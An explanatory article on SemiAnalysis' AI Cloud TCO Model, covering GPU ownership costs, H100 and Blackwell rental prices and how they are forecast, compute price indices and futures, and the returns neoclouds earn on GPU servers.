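# The SemiAnalysis AI Cloud TCO Model and the Economics of Renting Out GPUs

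## What is the AI Cloud TCO Model, and what does it say a GPU-hour costs?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm founded by Dylan Patel, covers semiconductors and AI data centers. It publishes a newsletter and sells institutions spreadsheet models of the industry. One of these, the AI Cloud TCO (total cost of ownership) Model, estimates the hourly cost of owning an AI chip, compares it with the hourly rental price, and calculates whether the owner makes money.

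Accelerators are chips built for AI computation. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though AMD also sells GPUs, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. Many companies that train or run AI models rent these chips instead of buying them. The rent is the price a customer pays per GPU-hour, which is one GPU available for one hour. Even Microsoft, which builds its own data centers, was spending about $200 million a month on rented GPUs in 2024, according to *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024).

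Patel and Nishball sort the companies on the supply side into four groups, which differ largely in their cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require on their money. Hyperscalers, the large general cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have the lowest because they have many other businesses to fall back on. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs. The giants among them in 2024 were CoreWeave (by far the largest), Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, and their capital costs more than the hyperscalers' does. Emerging neoclouds usually pay even more. There were a couple of dozen in 2024, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none running yet. Brokers and marketplaces own no GPUs. They match owners with renters for a cut, and mostly avoid betting on future rents.

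### What SemiAnalysis sells

Buyers of SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* get an Excel workbook, a dashboard, an introductory call with the analysts and a year of updates, which SemiAnalysis advertises as monthly at the top of its product page and quarterly further down. A newsletter subscription does not include the model, and the sales team quotes the price on request. The model dates back to at least October 2024, when Patel and Nishball were pointing their readers to it.

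The workbook has four modules. One holds benchmarks for each accelerator, covering its speed in training and in inference (running a finished model to answer users), its power draw and its hourly cost. It also has estimates of how many chips of each kind are in use, projected through 2028, and of vendors' shipments through 2034. A second module calculates the hourly cost of ownership and compares it with current rents and scenarios for future ones. Another gives price-to-performance ratios, such as dollars per million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

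The remaining module, the finance suite, models a cluster of GPUs from the first purchase to the end of its life. It produces an income statement, a balance sheet and a cash-flow statement, and uses them to calculate measures for investors. Net present value is today's worth of all the project's future cash flows, less the investment. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the yearly discount rate at which those cash flows are worth exactly what the owner invested. Residual value is what a GPU is still worth at a given date, based on the cash it can still earn. Users can change most inputs, including the mix of debt and equity, the physical life of the GPUs, repairs, tax, how long customers' prices stay fixed, how much customers pay in advance, and the depreciation period (the number of years over which the accounts spread a server's purchase price). An older description of SemiAnalysis' *AI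 Cloud TCO Model* also lists electricity, maintenance contracts, and sales and marketing costs.

SemiAnalysis names three types of customer for the model. Cloud operators want to know which accelerators to buy and what to charge. Investors and lenders want to know whether those operators can pay them back. Companies that rent GPUs want to know what a fair price is and when to sign a long contract.

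Only paying clients of SemiAnalysis get the model's workbook, the cost of capital for each kind of buyer, and the full breakdown of each hourly total. The free openings of the firm's newsletter articles contain worked examples and some totals. InferenceX, its public benchmark of how fast different chips run AI models, includes an hourly cost for each chip. A public price table from SemiAnalysis lists some rents for Nvidia's H100 up to March 2026 and leaves the other chips blank.

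The firm also has dealings with companies whose costs it estimates. Nebius commissioned the comparison of cluster costs in its *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, in which Nebius was the cheapest. CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and others donated the more than $50 million of hardware that InferenceX runs on, according to 龙's report on an interview with Patel, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*.

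### Building up the cost of an hour

Ownership cost is what the owner of a GPU pays per GPU-hour for equipment, capital, space, power and upkeep. SemiAnalysis calls this "TCO", but also uses that term for a customer's full bill for a rented cluster. The equipment part starts from capex, the money the owner spends up front on servers, networking, storage and installation. Space usually means colocation, which is renting room, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data center.

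Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, gave a simple version of the sum in December 2023. Their owner is a fairly poor data center operator who buys a server with eight H100s, the standard AI chip of the time, and borrows at 13% interest. Capital costs come to $7,025 a month and hosting to $1,871. A month has about 730 hours, so the cost per GPU-hour is

($7,025 + $1,871) ÷ (8 × 730) ≈ $1.52,

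against a published figure of $1.525. Patel and Nishball called this a simplified framework and added that many of its assumptions did not match real colocation at the time. They kept the more realistic figures for subscribers.

The division counts all 730 hours, but utilization, the share of available GPU-hours that customers rent, is never quite 100%. At 80% utilization, each rented hour would cost the provider about $1.91.

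The same article estimates that an ordinary server built around central processors (CPUs) costs $301 a month in capital and $220 in hosting. Hosting is therefore 42% of the total, compared with 21% for the GPU server. Hyperscalers host more cheaply than most. One measure is power usage effectiveness, the energy a data center consumes divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Patel and Nishball put most colocation sites at 1.4 or worse and the newest sites for GPU clouds at about 1.25, while the big three clouds were getting close to 1. An advantage like that matters a lot for CPU servers but hardly at all for H100s, because Nvidia's margins make the chips so expensive that hardware accounts for most of the cost.

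This is how SemiAnalysis explains the rush of new GPU clouds in 2023, when it saw equity or debt proposals from more than a dozen firms. A company with a mediocre data center could compete if it could raise the money. It also needed much less software than a general cloud, since customers who rent whole GPU servers for long periods have little use for services such as managed databases.

The capital charge works like a loan payment. An owner who borrows an amount P at a monthly interest rate r, and repays it in n equal monthly installments, pays each month

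P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

For P, a later article has a convenient figure. By August 2025 an H100 server cost around $190,000, and about $250,000 with storage, networking and other items, for a typical hyperscaler, according to Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. Suppose the money costs 10% a year and the loan runs for five years. Then r is 0.00833, n is 60, and the payment is about $5,312 a month, or $0.91 per GPU-hour before any operating costs. The 10% and the five years are illustrations and do not come from SemiAnalysis. Other choices give quite different answers for the same $250,000 server (again illustrative, in dollars per GPU-hour):

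| Cost of capital | Over 4 years | Over 5 years | Over 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $0.99 | $0.81 | $0.69 |
| 10% | $1.09 | $0.91 | $0.79 |
| 15% | $1.19 | $1.02 | $0.91 |

The formula is cruder than the workbook because it applies one rate to both debt and equity and treats the server as worthless after the last payment. But it shows why the groups of providers have different costs even when they buy the same chip. In the 2023 example, assuming a five-year loan, cutting the interest rate from 13% to 5% saves about $0.21 per GPU-hour, while halving the hosting bill saves $0.16.

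The table also shows how much the hourly cost depends on the depreciation period. The SemiAnalysis model uses four years. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe this as conservative in *Vera Rubin*, noting that most neoclouds and hyperscalers depreciate their servers over five or six. How long a GPU can earn money is disputed, and the answer affects returns even more than it affects hourly cost.

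### What the equipment costs

An owner has some control over capex. In the October 2024 article, Patel and Nishball priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s at about $318,000 per server, not counting storage, with Nvidia's reference design and $283,000 with SemiAnalysis' own design.

Part of the saving is inside the server. Training a model leaves the CPU mostly idle, so a mid-range CPU will do, and so will one terabyte of ordinary memory instead of two. They also drop two Nvidia network processors meant for clouds that rent out CPU cores. Those changes take $13,600 off a $270,000 machine. The network that links the GPUs offers more. By placing the top-level switches in a rack between the others, the builder can connect switches with copper cables instead of costly optical ones, and since most traffic stays within groups of 32 servers, half as many top-level switches are enough. Together that cuts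 the cost of this network by 31.6%. (A still cheaper layout saves 34.8% but causes congestion, which is a problem for a cloud with many tenants.)

The $35,000 difference per server is worth about $0.13 per GPU-hour when spread over five years at 10%, which is equal to a 40% cut in the 2023 hosting bill. Patel and Nishball also advise neoclouds to refuse Nvidia's cluster-management software, which most customers would not use. Its list price is $4,500 per GPU per year, or $0.51 per GPU-hour when spread over every hour of the year.

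In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) surveyed GPU clouds and found that Nvidia charges all customers about the same for GPUs, but not for networking. A neocloud could pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same switch. The effect on total cost is modest. In their comparison of two similar clusters, a neocloud paid 94% more for networking, which raised its all-in capital cost by 10%.

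Nvidia sells its newer chips by the rack. The GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they work almost as one machine. In August 2025 a hyperscaler paid about $3.1 million for the rack, or $3.9 million including networking, storage and other items. The full price works out to roughly $54,000 per GPU, compared with $31,000 for an H100. Patel and Nishball estimate that the total ownership cost of a GB200 is about 1.6 times that of an H100, so it has to do at least 1.6 times the work to be the better purchase.

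Estimates for the next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, are further apart. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues put its capital cost for a hyperscaler at $3.28 per GPU-hour over four years, compared with $2.86 for AMD's rival MI4XX. For 72 GPUs over four years, $3.28 an hour comes to about $8.3 million including financing, so the rack itself must have cost less than that in their model. In June analysts at the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $9.1 million, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Memory prices probably explain most of the difference. Bernstein used the prices it expects in 2027, when the fast memory attached to the GPU may cost three times as much as in mid-2026, and called the widely quoted figure of $8 million out of date for that reason. Chu and colleagues expected to raise their server costs as memory prices rose.

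### The published hourly costs

The model's latest hourly figures date from July 2026 and appear on SemiAnalysis' InferenceX pages for each chip: *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, *NVIDIA H200 SXM* (an H100 with more memory), *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* and *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (the upgraded Blackwell rack).

| Chip | Power per chip, all-in | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | "Retail" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1.37 kW | $1.17 | $1.55 | $1.78 |
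| H200 | 1.37 kW | $1.22 | $1.59 | $2.05 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.87 kW | $1.86 | – | $4.00 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2.12 kW | $2.31 | – | $5.00 |

For the two Blackwell racks, SemiAnalysis labels the hyperscaler column as the cost of owning the rack at large hyperscaler volume. It does not define "retail", but the retail figure for those racks is more than twice that cost, so it looks more like a rental price. The power column includes each chip's share of CPUs, network cards and cooling, so the H100 is listed at 1.37 kW, although the chip alone draws 0.7 kW. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 would cost 14 cents an hour, about an eighth of the hyperscaler's total hourly cost.

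A neocloud's H100 costs a third more per hour than a hyperscaler's. More expensive networking can explain only part of the gap, judging by its 10% effect on capital cost, so most of the gap presumably comes from financing and hosting.

The $1.17 is surprisingly low. At its August 2025 price of $250,000, the server alone costs $0.89 per GPU-hour over four years, before interest. That leaves $0.28 for interest, space, power and upkeep, but hosting alone cost $0.32 in the 2023 example. Either hyperscalers host and borrow very cheaply or the server has become cheaper since August 2025, and the public numbers are not enough to tell which.

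*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) put the ownership cost of Vera Rubin at $3.57 per GPU-hour in July 2026. Its figures for the older racks, $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300, are within a few cents of those on InferenceX. Bernstein's figure of $9.1 million for the rack is too high to be consistent with the $3.57, since over four years the rack alone would come to $3.61 per GPU-hour, without interest or electricity. No newer estimate has come out, and SemiAnalysis' public dashboard, *Agentic inference costs*, still uses the July costs to convert benchmark results from October 2026 into dollars.

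The ratio between two chips' ownership costs can shift within a few months. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues wrote that a GB300 cost only about 70% more to own than an H100. The July figures put the difference at 97% for a hyperscaler. Prices may have changed between May and July, or the May ratio may refer to another kind of buyer.

### From an hour to a token

Someone who runs a language model cares less about the cost of an hour than about what comes out of it. The conversion is a division, which NVIDIA writes as

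cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per GPU per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token from the TCO model's hourly cost and the throughput from InferenceX. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, both chips run the open model DeepSeek R1 and serve each user 54 tokens per second. A million tokens, input and output combined, cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200. These costs imply that the H100 processes about 550 tokens per second and the GB200 about 6,300. The GB200 costs 1.6 times as much per hour but processes more than eleven times as many tokens, so its tokens are 86% cheaper.

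The cost per token depends heavily on how fast each user gets an answer. A chip that serves many users at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer. At 100 tokens per second per user, the H100 can handle only about 16 requests at a time, and its cost rises to $2.18 per million tokens. The GB200 is 20 times cheaper at that speed.

These multiples need some caution because the best rack configurations use separate groups of chips to read the prompt and to write the answer. According to a note in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, the cost per token for such setups counts only one of the two groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the cost for a system that does both jobs on the same chips.

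Improvements in Nvidia's software also cut the cost of training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from 72 cents per million tokens in January 2024 to 54.2 cents in December. Patel and Nishball's August 2025 article calculated both figures for the same 128 H100s and held the cost of each chip at $1.42 per hour, so the drop came entirely from software.

Vera Rubin's advantage per dollar is smaller so far. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's measurements from a pre-production Rubin rack, again running DeepSeek R1, with the GB200's performance in July 2026. The GB200's output tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and 3 times as much at 200. Rubin costs nearly twice as much per hour, so it needs almost three times the output per chip to achieve even the 1.5-fold advantage.

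The same method can also show a competitor's chip ahead of Nvidia's. In a September 2026 test on the open model Qwen 3.5, Google's seventh-generation TPU gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, the Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026, *The Iron(wood) Throne*).

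## How does the model forecast rents, and was it right about the H100?

SemiAnalysis also uses its estimates of ownership costs to forecast rents. It reasons that renters pay for the work a chip does, so rents for older chips must fall when a cheaper way to do that work arrives. The forecast was right about the direction of H100 rents until October 2025. The rent on a one-year contract then rose by almost 40% in five months, while cloud providers were installing Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips.

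### From costs to rents

Patel, Chen and Nishball set out the forecasting method in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (March 2025). The method's three main inputs are ownership cost, the installed base (how many chips of each type are in use around the world) and throughput (how much work a chip does in an hour). SemiAnalysis estimates the installed base from shipments and supply-chain research. Its engineers measured throughput for some systems and estimated it from the specifications for others.

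The calculation goes like this:

cost of compute for a chip = its hourly ownership cost ÷ its throughput

market cost of compute = the average of those costs, weighted by installed base

rent of a chip = market cost of compute × its throughput

The cost of compute is measured in dollars per million tokens for inference and in dollars per hour per effective petaflop for training. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and "effective" refers to the speed a chip sustains on a real job.

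Suppose an old chip costs $1.50 an hour to own and does one unit of work in that time, while a new chip costs $2.40 and does four. A unit of work then costs $1.50 on the old chip and $0.60 on the new one. The rents depend on how far the new chip has spread (the numbers are illustrative):

| New chip's share of installed base | Market cost per unit of work | Old chip's rent | New chip's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
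| 10% | $1.41 | $1.41 | $5.64 |
| 50% | $1.05 | $1.05 | $4.20 |
| 90% | $0.69 | $0.69 | $2.76 |

The old chip's owner loses money as soon as the new chip appears, and loses more as the new chip spreads. Owners of the new chip make large profits at first, because the average still mostly reflects old chips. None of the three inputs measures demand, so doubling the number of customers would not change any rent in the table.

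Patel and colleagues give an example that skips the averaging and assumes the GB200 NVL72 alone sets the market cost of compute. If a GB200 rents for $2.20 an hour, a buyer would be indifferent between it and an H100 at $0.98 an hour. The example has no date, and both the $2.20 and the GB200's dominance are assumptions, so it was not a prediction that H100s would rent for $0.98 at any particular time.

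The article puts the H100's discount at 65%, but $0.98 is only 55% below $2.20. A 65% discount would give $0.77. The $0.98 probably comes from the same passage's estimate that training costs 56% less on a GB200 than on an H100, since taking 56% off $2.20 leaves $0.97. But taking the saving straight off the rent works only if the two chips cost the same to own for an hour. If a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much, as SemiAnalysis estimated in August 2025, it has to do 3.6 times the work per hour to make training 56% cheaper, and the matching H100 rent is about $0.60. For inference, where the article puts the saving at 75%, the same calculation gives $0.34, so $0.98 is higher than the method implies for either use.

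### What H100s rented for

Customers can rent on demand, by the hour and with no commitment, or sign a contract for months or years at a lower price. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* covers both. It also includes the composite index itself, a weighted average of prices from across the market. All prices are in dollars per GPU-hour:

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
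|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | sold out | 2.83 |
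| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | sold out | – |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the one-year prices assume that the customer pays about a quarter in advance.

Rents were high in 2023 because H100s were scarce. According to Patel and colleagues, they fell throughout 2024 as production increased and, late in the year, as buyers turned their attention to Blackwell. The launch of a model by the Chinese lab DeepSeek briefly steadied the market in early 2025 and even raised rents for the H200. But in March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "when Blackwells start shipping in volume, you couldn't even give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

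In the same month, Patel and colleagues looked back at their model's April 2024 forecast and called it "dead on", with an error of 2–3% for the H100. That is a good result, because the middle of the one-year range fell from $2.35 to $1.95 over that time, so a forecast of no change would have been about 20% too high. However, SemiAnalysis was judging its own forecast, and the reported error is smaller than the uncertainty about the actual rent, since one-year rents in early 2025 ranged from $1.80 to $2.10, about 8% either side of the middle.

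The forecast's success is also weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Blackwell was not yet shipping in volume, so cheap Blackwell compute could hardly have been setting the price. SemiAnalysis itself attributes most of the fall in rents to a growing supply of H100s. Blackwell's arrival was a harder test of the method.

Patel and colleagues expected rents to keep declining in the medium to long term, and advised owners to protect themselves by signing long contracts. The decline continued for half a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) puts the low for one-year contracts at $1.70 in October 2025. The rent had risen to $2.35 by March 2026.

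The public one-year series ends in April 2026, so later readings come from other measures, mostly of shorter rentals. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October. The most recent figure is $2.95 on November 28, up 2.1% in a week, from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). That article does not name its index, so I would not read a trend into these figures.

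List prices rose too. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that between August and October 2026, Amazon raised its price for H100s reserved and paid for in advance from $5.19 to $5.97, while the GPU cloud Runpod's price rose from $3.29 to $3.99. All of these prices are far above $0.98.

### Why rents rose while compute got cheaper

SemiAnalysis dates the turn to late 2025, when companies were rapidly adopting open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and inference was growing quickly. In early 2026, image and video generators added to the demand, as did agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, often with many copies running at once. Annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

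Customers were also not very sensitive to price. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost. If so, rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. The estimate is based partly on the firm's own heavy use of Claude Code, and other companies' returns may well be lower.

Meanwhile, some of the new supply did not arrive on time. Memory prices rose sharply in January 2026, with contract prices for two common types heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. The more expensive servers lowered the returns on a new cluster, so some operators delayed or dropped their projects.

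Older chips did not come back to the market either. AI labs were building large Blackwell clusters but also renewed their H100 and H200 contracts, so other customers could not rent those chips. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the price customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026.

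A shortage like this removes the mechanism behind the forecast. A renter who can choose between an H100 and a GB200 will pay no more for the H100 than the same work would cost on the GB200, which limits the H100's rent. If no GB200s are available, that limit disappears, and the rent can rise to whatever the work is worth to the next customer in line. 정 describes this happening in September 2026, when companies that could not get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips turned to H100s.

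SemiAnalysis gives much the same explanation, that compute of every kind is in demand "no matter the relative performance given such an aggressive shortage". It says the whole market wrongly expected rents to fall steeply, although SemiAnalysis itself had argued in a March 2025 article that they would. Only clients can see the model's forecasts for 2026, so the size of the error is not public.

Using the GB200's market price in place of its cost would only partly fix the method. If the GB200's "retail" figure of $4.00 from July 2026 is a rent, the ratio from the $0.98 example implies an H100 rent of $1.78. Ornn's index was about $0.90 above that a few weeks later.

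The ratio is also a problem because it depends on the job. The DeepSeek R1 test showed a more than elevenfold gap, which would turn the same $4.00 into an H100 rent of about $0.35. But SemiAnalysis notes that the H100 can still be the best value for some training work. A chip's rent depends on the customers who want it most, and an average over many kinds of work can fail to reflect theirs.

Relative cost should matter again once renters can choose. SemiAnalysis says the timing depends on how much capacity the GB300 clusters add, whether shortages of advanced chips and memory get worse, and how fast the AI labs' revenue grows. In April 2026 it thought rents were more likely to rise than fall. Ornn's September reading and the higher list prices in October fit that view.

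### Why the published rents disagree

In March 2026 SemiAnalysis was publishing two rental prices for an H100, $2.35 for a one-year contract and $2.80 on its composite index. The contract price had risen 38% since October, while the composite had fallen four cents. These opposite movements are odder than the gap between the prices, which is normal for a contract price and a broader average.

SemiAnalysis gets the contract price from a survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and checks their answers against transactions, including a few that it arranged itself. Most GPU rental happens under contracts of six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, so a survey can capture deals that never appear on a website. But the survey comes out only once a month, and outsiders cannot inspect the answers.

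SemiAnalysis builds the composite, an hourly figure, from hyperscaler, neocloud and marketplace prices and its survey results. Several rules keep it steady. Hyperscalers, which charge more than neoclouds, get more weight. The composite also rejects implausible jumps, carries a provider's last price forward for a while if the data feed fails, and blends in new survey results gradually.

Providers also tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods while utilization rises and falls. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, so renters could learn little from a posted price about what they would have to pay to get one.

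Two other companies publish H100 indices that exchanges want to use. Silicon Data launched a daily index in May 2025 that draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusts for differences between H100 systems (Silicon Data, 2025). Ornn's index uses only completed transactions in the spot market, where customers rent at the current price, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026).

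The two indices can show nearly the same price after moving very differently. In late May 2026 they were a cent apart, at $2.64 and $2.63. But Silicon Data's index had risen gradually, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the Silicon Data indices. The guide treats this as an advantage of Silicon Data's index. I'm not sure it is, because spot prices can swing a lot when few chips are free, and an index of completed deals should then swing with them.

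Advertised prices were higher. In the week of the $2.74 transaction reading, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers, according to EconoTimes. Some indices, such as AIMultiple's *GPU Index*, cover only advertised prices and leave out negotiated contracts. The index company CF Benchmarks introduced its own neocloud index in July. Its methodology document, *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), gave as one reason that no single transparent reference price was widely established.

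The one-year survey is probably the best of these measures for checking SemiAnalysis' forecasts, since it covers the part of the market where most of the money is. But SemiAnalysis then supplies both the forecast and the result it is checked against.

### Have GPU futures launched?

A futures market would provide an outside check on the model's rent forecasts, because the prices of contracts for later months show what traders expect rents to be. The futures planned for GPUs would be settled in cash, based on the difference between an agreed price and an index. If a neocloud sells a future at $2.80 and the index falls to $2.00, it collects $0.80 per GPU-hour, which makes up for the lower rent it gets from customers.

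In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs the largest derivatives exchanges in the US, announced plans to launch futures on H100 and B200 rents on October 5, pending regulatory review. Each contract would represent a month's rent and follow one of Silicon Data's indices. Its competitor Intercontinental Exchange had announced plans in May for futures on Ornn's index.

CME's contracts did not launch on schedule. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) on August 21 and gave the public 60 days to reply. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Basar (2026), in *CME on Track for Record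 Year*, reported that on October 23 Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later".

Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator had received more than 100 responses by the end of October. Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were also waiting for permission in mid-November, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*. No CME launch had been reported by early December. Architect already runs GPU rental futures with no expiry date on an exchange in Bermuda, using Ornn's data, according to the cloud company Spheron.

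*CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley Austin, lists opaque pricing among the regulator's worries. In the winter of 2025–26, it could have left a company with a hedge that didn't cover its rising rent. Suppose the company rented H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then needed more in March and had to pay $2.35. The extra $0.65 an hour comes to about $5,700 per GPU over a year. If it had hedged with a future on an index that moved like SemiAnalysis' composite, the future would have lost four cents an hour over the same five months.

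## When does a neocloud earn its money back?

A neocloud pays for its servers at the start and collects rent over several years, so its return depends on prices nobody knows when it orders the hardware. An H100 server that rents steadily at the October 2025 price returns about 14% a year over five years. If the rent falls steeply after two years, the owner never recovers the purchase price. A long contract protects the owner, provided the customer keeps paying.

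### One server over five years

This example is our own and does not come from SemiAnalysis' workbook. The owner pays $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server with its storage and networking, which was the 2025 price for a hyperscaler. Hosting costs $0.32 per GPU-hour, as in the 2023 example from Patel and Nishball. Customers rent 80% of the hours, but the owner pays for hosting every hour. After five years the server is worth nothing. We leave out taxes and overheads such as sales staff.

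Eight GPUs provide 70,080 GPU-hours a year. At a rent of $1.70, the yearly cash is

70,080 × (0.80 × $1.70 − $0.32) ≈ $72,900.

The IRR is the rate r that solves

$250,000 = $72,900 ÷ (1 + r) + $72,900 ÷ (1 + r)² + … + $72,900 ÷ (1 + r)⁵,

which gives about 14%. Other assumptions change the result a lot:

| Case | Cash over five years | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rent of $1.70 | $364,000 | 14% |
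| Steady rent of $2.35 | $547,000 | 33% |
| $1.70 for two years, then $0.98 | $243,000 | negative |
| $1.70, falling evenly to half by year five | $245,000 | negative |
| $2.35, falling evenly to half by year five | $382,000 | 19% |
| Steady $1.70, but 60% utilization | $245,000 | negative |
| Steady $1.70, but a server costing 10% more | $364,000 | 10% |

The rise in one-year rents from $1.70 to $2.35 more than doubles the return, because server and hosting costs stay the same. SemiAnalysis gives $0.98 as a hypothetical H100 rent in a market dominated by the GB200. Even if rents don't fall to that level until the third year, the owner ends up about $7,000 short.

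The last row is closer to a neocloud's position, since the neocloud paid about 10% more than the hyperscaler in SemiAnalysis' comparison of two clusters. The extra cost lowers the return to 10%, which also has to cover the neocloud's higher cost of capital.

Cheah (2024) made a similar calculation in *$2 H100s*, an October guest article for the newsletter Latent Space, and advised readers not to buy H100s. Cheah, whose company Featherless.AI runs open models for customers, put the cost at $50,000 or more per GPU, excluding electricity and cooling, compared with $31,250 in the example above. He also assumed that GPUs last five years, that customers rent every available hour, and that the rent gradually falls by half. On those assumptions, an owner renting out GPUs on demand had to start at $2.85 an hour to earn slightly more than 10% a year, and lost money below $1.65.

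Cheah thought that even assuming rents would halve over five years might be optimistic, since they were then falling by at least 40% a year. So far rents have held up much better than that, and one-year rents were higher in April 2026 than when he wrote. But someone deciding whether to buy GPUs in 2024 could not have counted on a shortage two years later.

### How contracts shift the risk

The owner takes nearly all the risk on short rentals, which SemiAnalysis defines as on-demand, spot and contracts of less than three months. On-demand prices rarely change, so a drop in demand first lowers utilization, which alone can ruin the return.

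Contracts of three months to about three years mostly serve smaller AI labs and other companies whose products depend on AI. Large neoclouds prefer two- or three-year contracts to one-year contracts. But even a two-year contract at $1.70 brings in only $146,000 on the $250,000 server, so the investment still depends on finding a good tenant for the remaining three years.

The big AI labs sign contracts for four or five years, most often five. These deals typically cover 50 to 100 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. The neocloud can borrow for the length of the contract, so it doesn't have to repay a loan after the rent has stopped. SemiAnalysis estimates most such deals lock in a project IRR in the teens.

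Project IRR is the return on the whole investment, regardless of who supplies the money. The shareholders' return also depends on the interest rate on the debt. Suppose the owner of the $1.70 server borrows 80% of the price and repays the loan in equal yearly installments over five years. The shareholders earn about 38% a year on their $50,000 if the interest rate is 7.25%, but only about 6% if it is 16%.

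Both interest rates are close to what CoreWeave faced in November 2026. It was planning a loan tied to customer contracts, with a yield of 7% to 7.5% discussed in early talks (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Some of its existing bonds were yielding more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Heavy borrowing is dangerous without a contract. If the rent in the example falls to $0.98, the server brings in about $32,500 a year, less than the $49,100 in payments on the cheaper loan.

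Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and passes the computing power on to an AI lab. Lenders then depend on the hyperscaler's credit instead of the lab's, so the neocloud can borrow cheaply. The hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue in return for taking on the risk that the lab can't pay.

Customers can also supply some of the money. By 2026 some were offering to prepay more than 20% on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual. If the customer in the example pays 20% of the five years' rent on the first day, the neocloud needs only about $155,000 from other sources, and the IRR rises from 14% to 22%. But the neocloud then owes service it has already been paid for, so it collects less cash in each year of the contract.

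When rents rise, owners whose contracts are about to end gain first, especially if they have many H100s. Providers with new capacity coming online soon gain too. An owner halfway through a five-year deal gets nothing extra until the deal expires. If rents fall, owners lose in the same order, starting with those on short contracts.

A long contract can still fail to protect a neocloud from falling rents. If AI revenue disappoints, labs may stop paying just as rents fall, and the neocloud would have to find new tenants at the lower price. If a lab goes bankrupt after two years and the market price is $0.98, the neocloud takes the same loss as in the table, less any prepayment it can keep.

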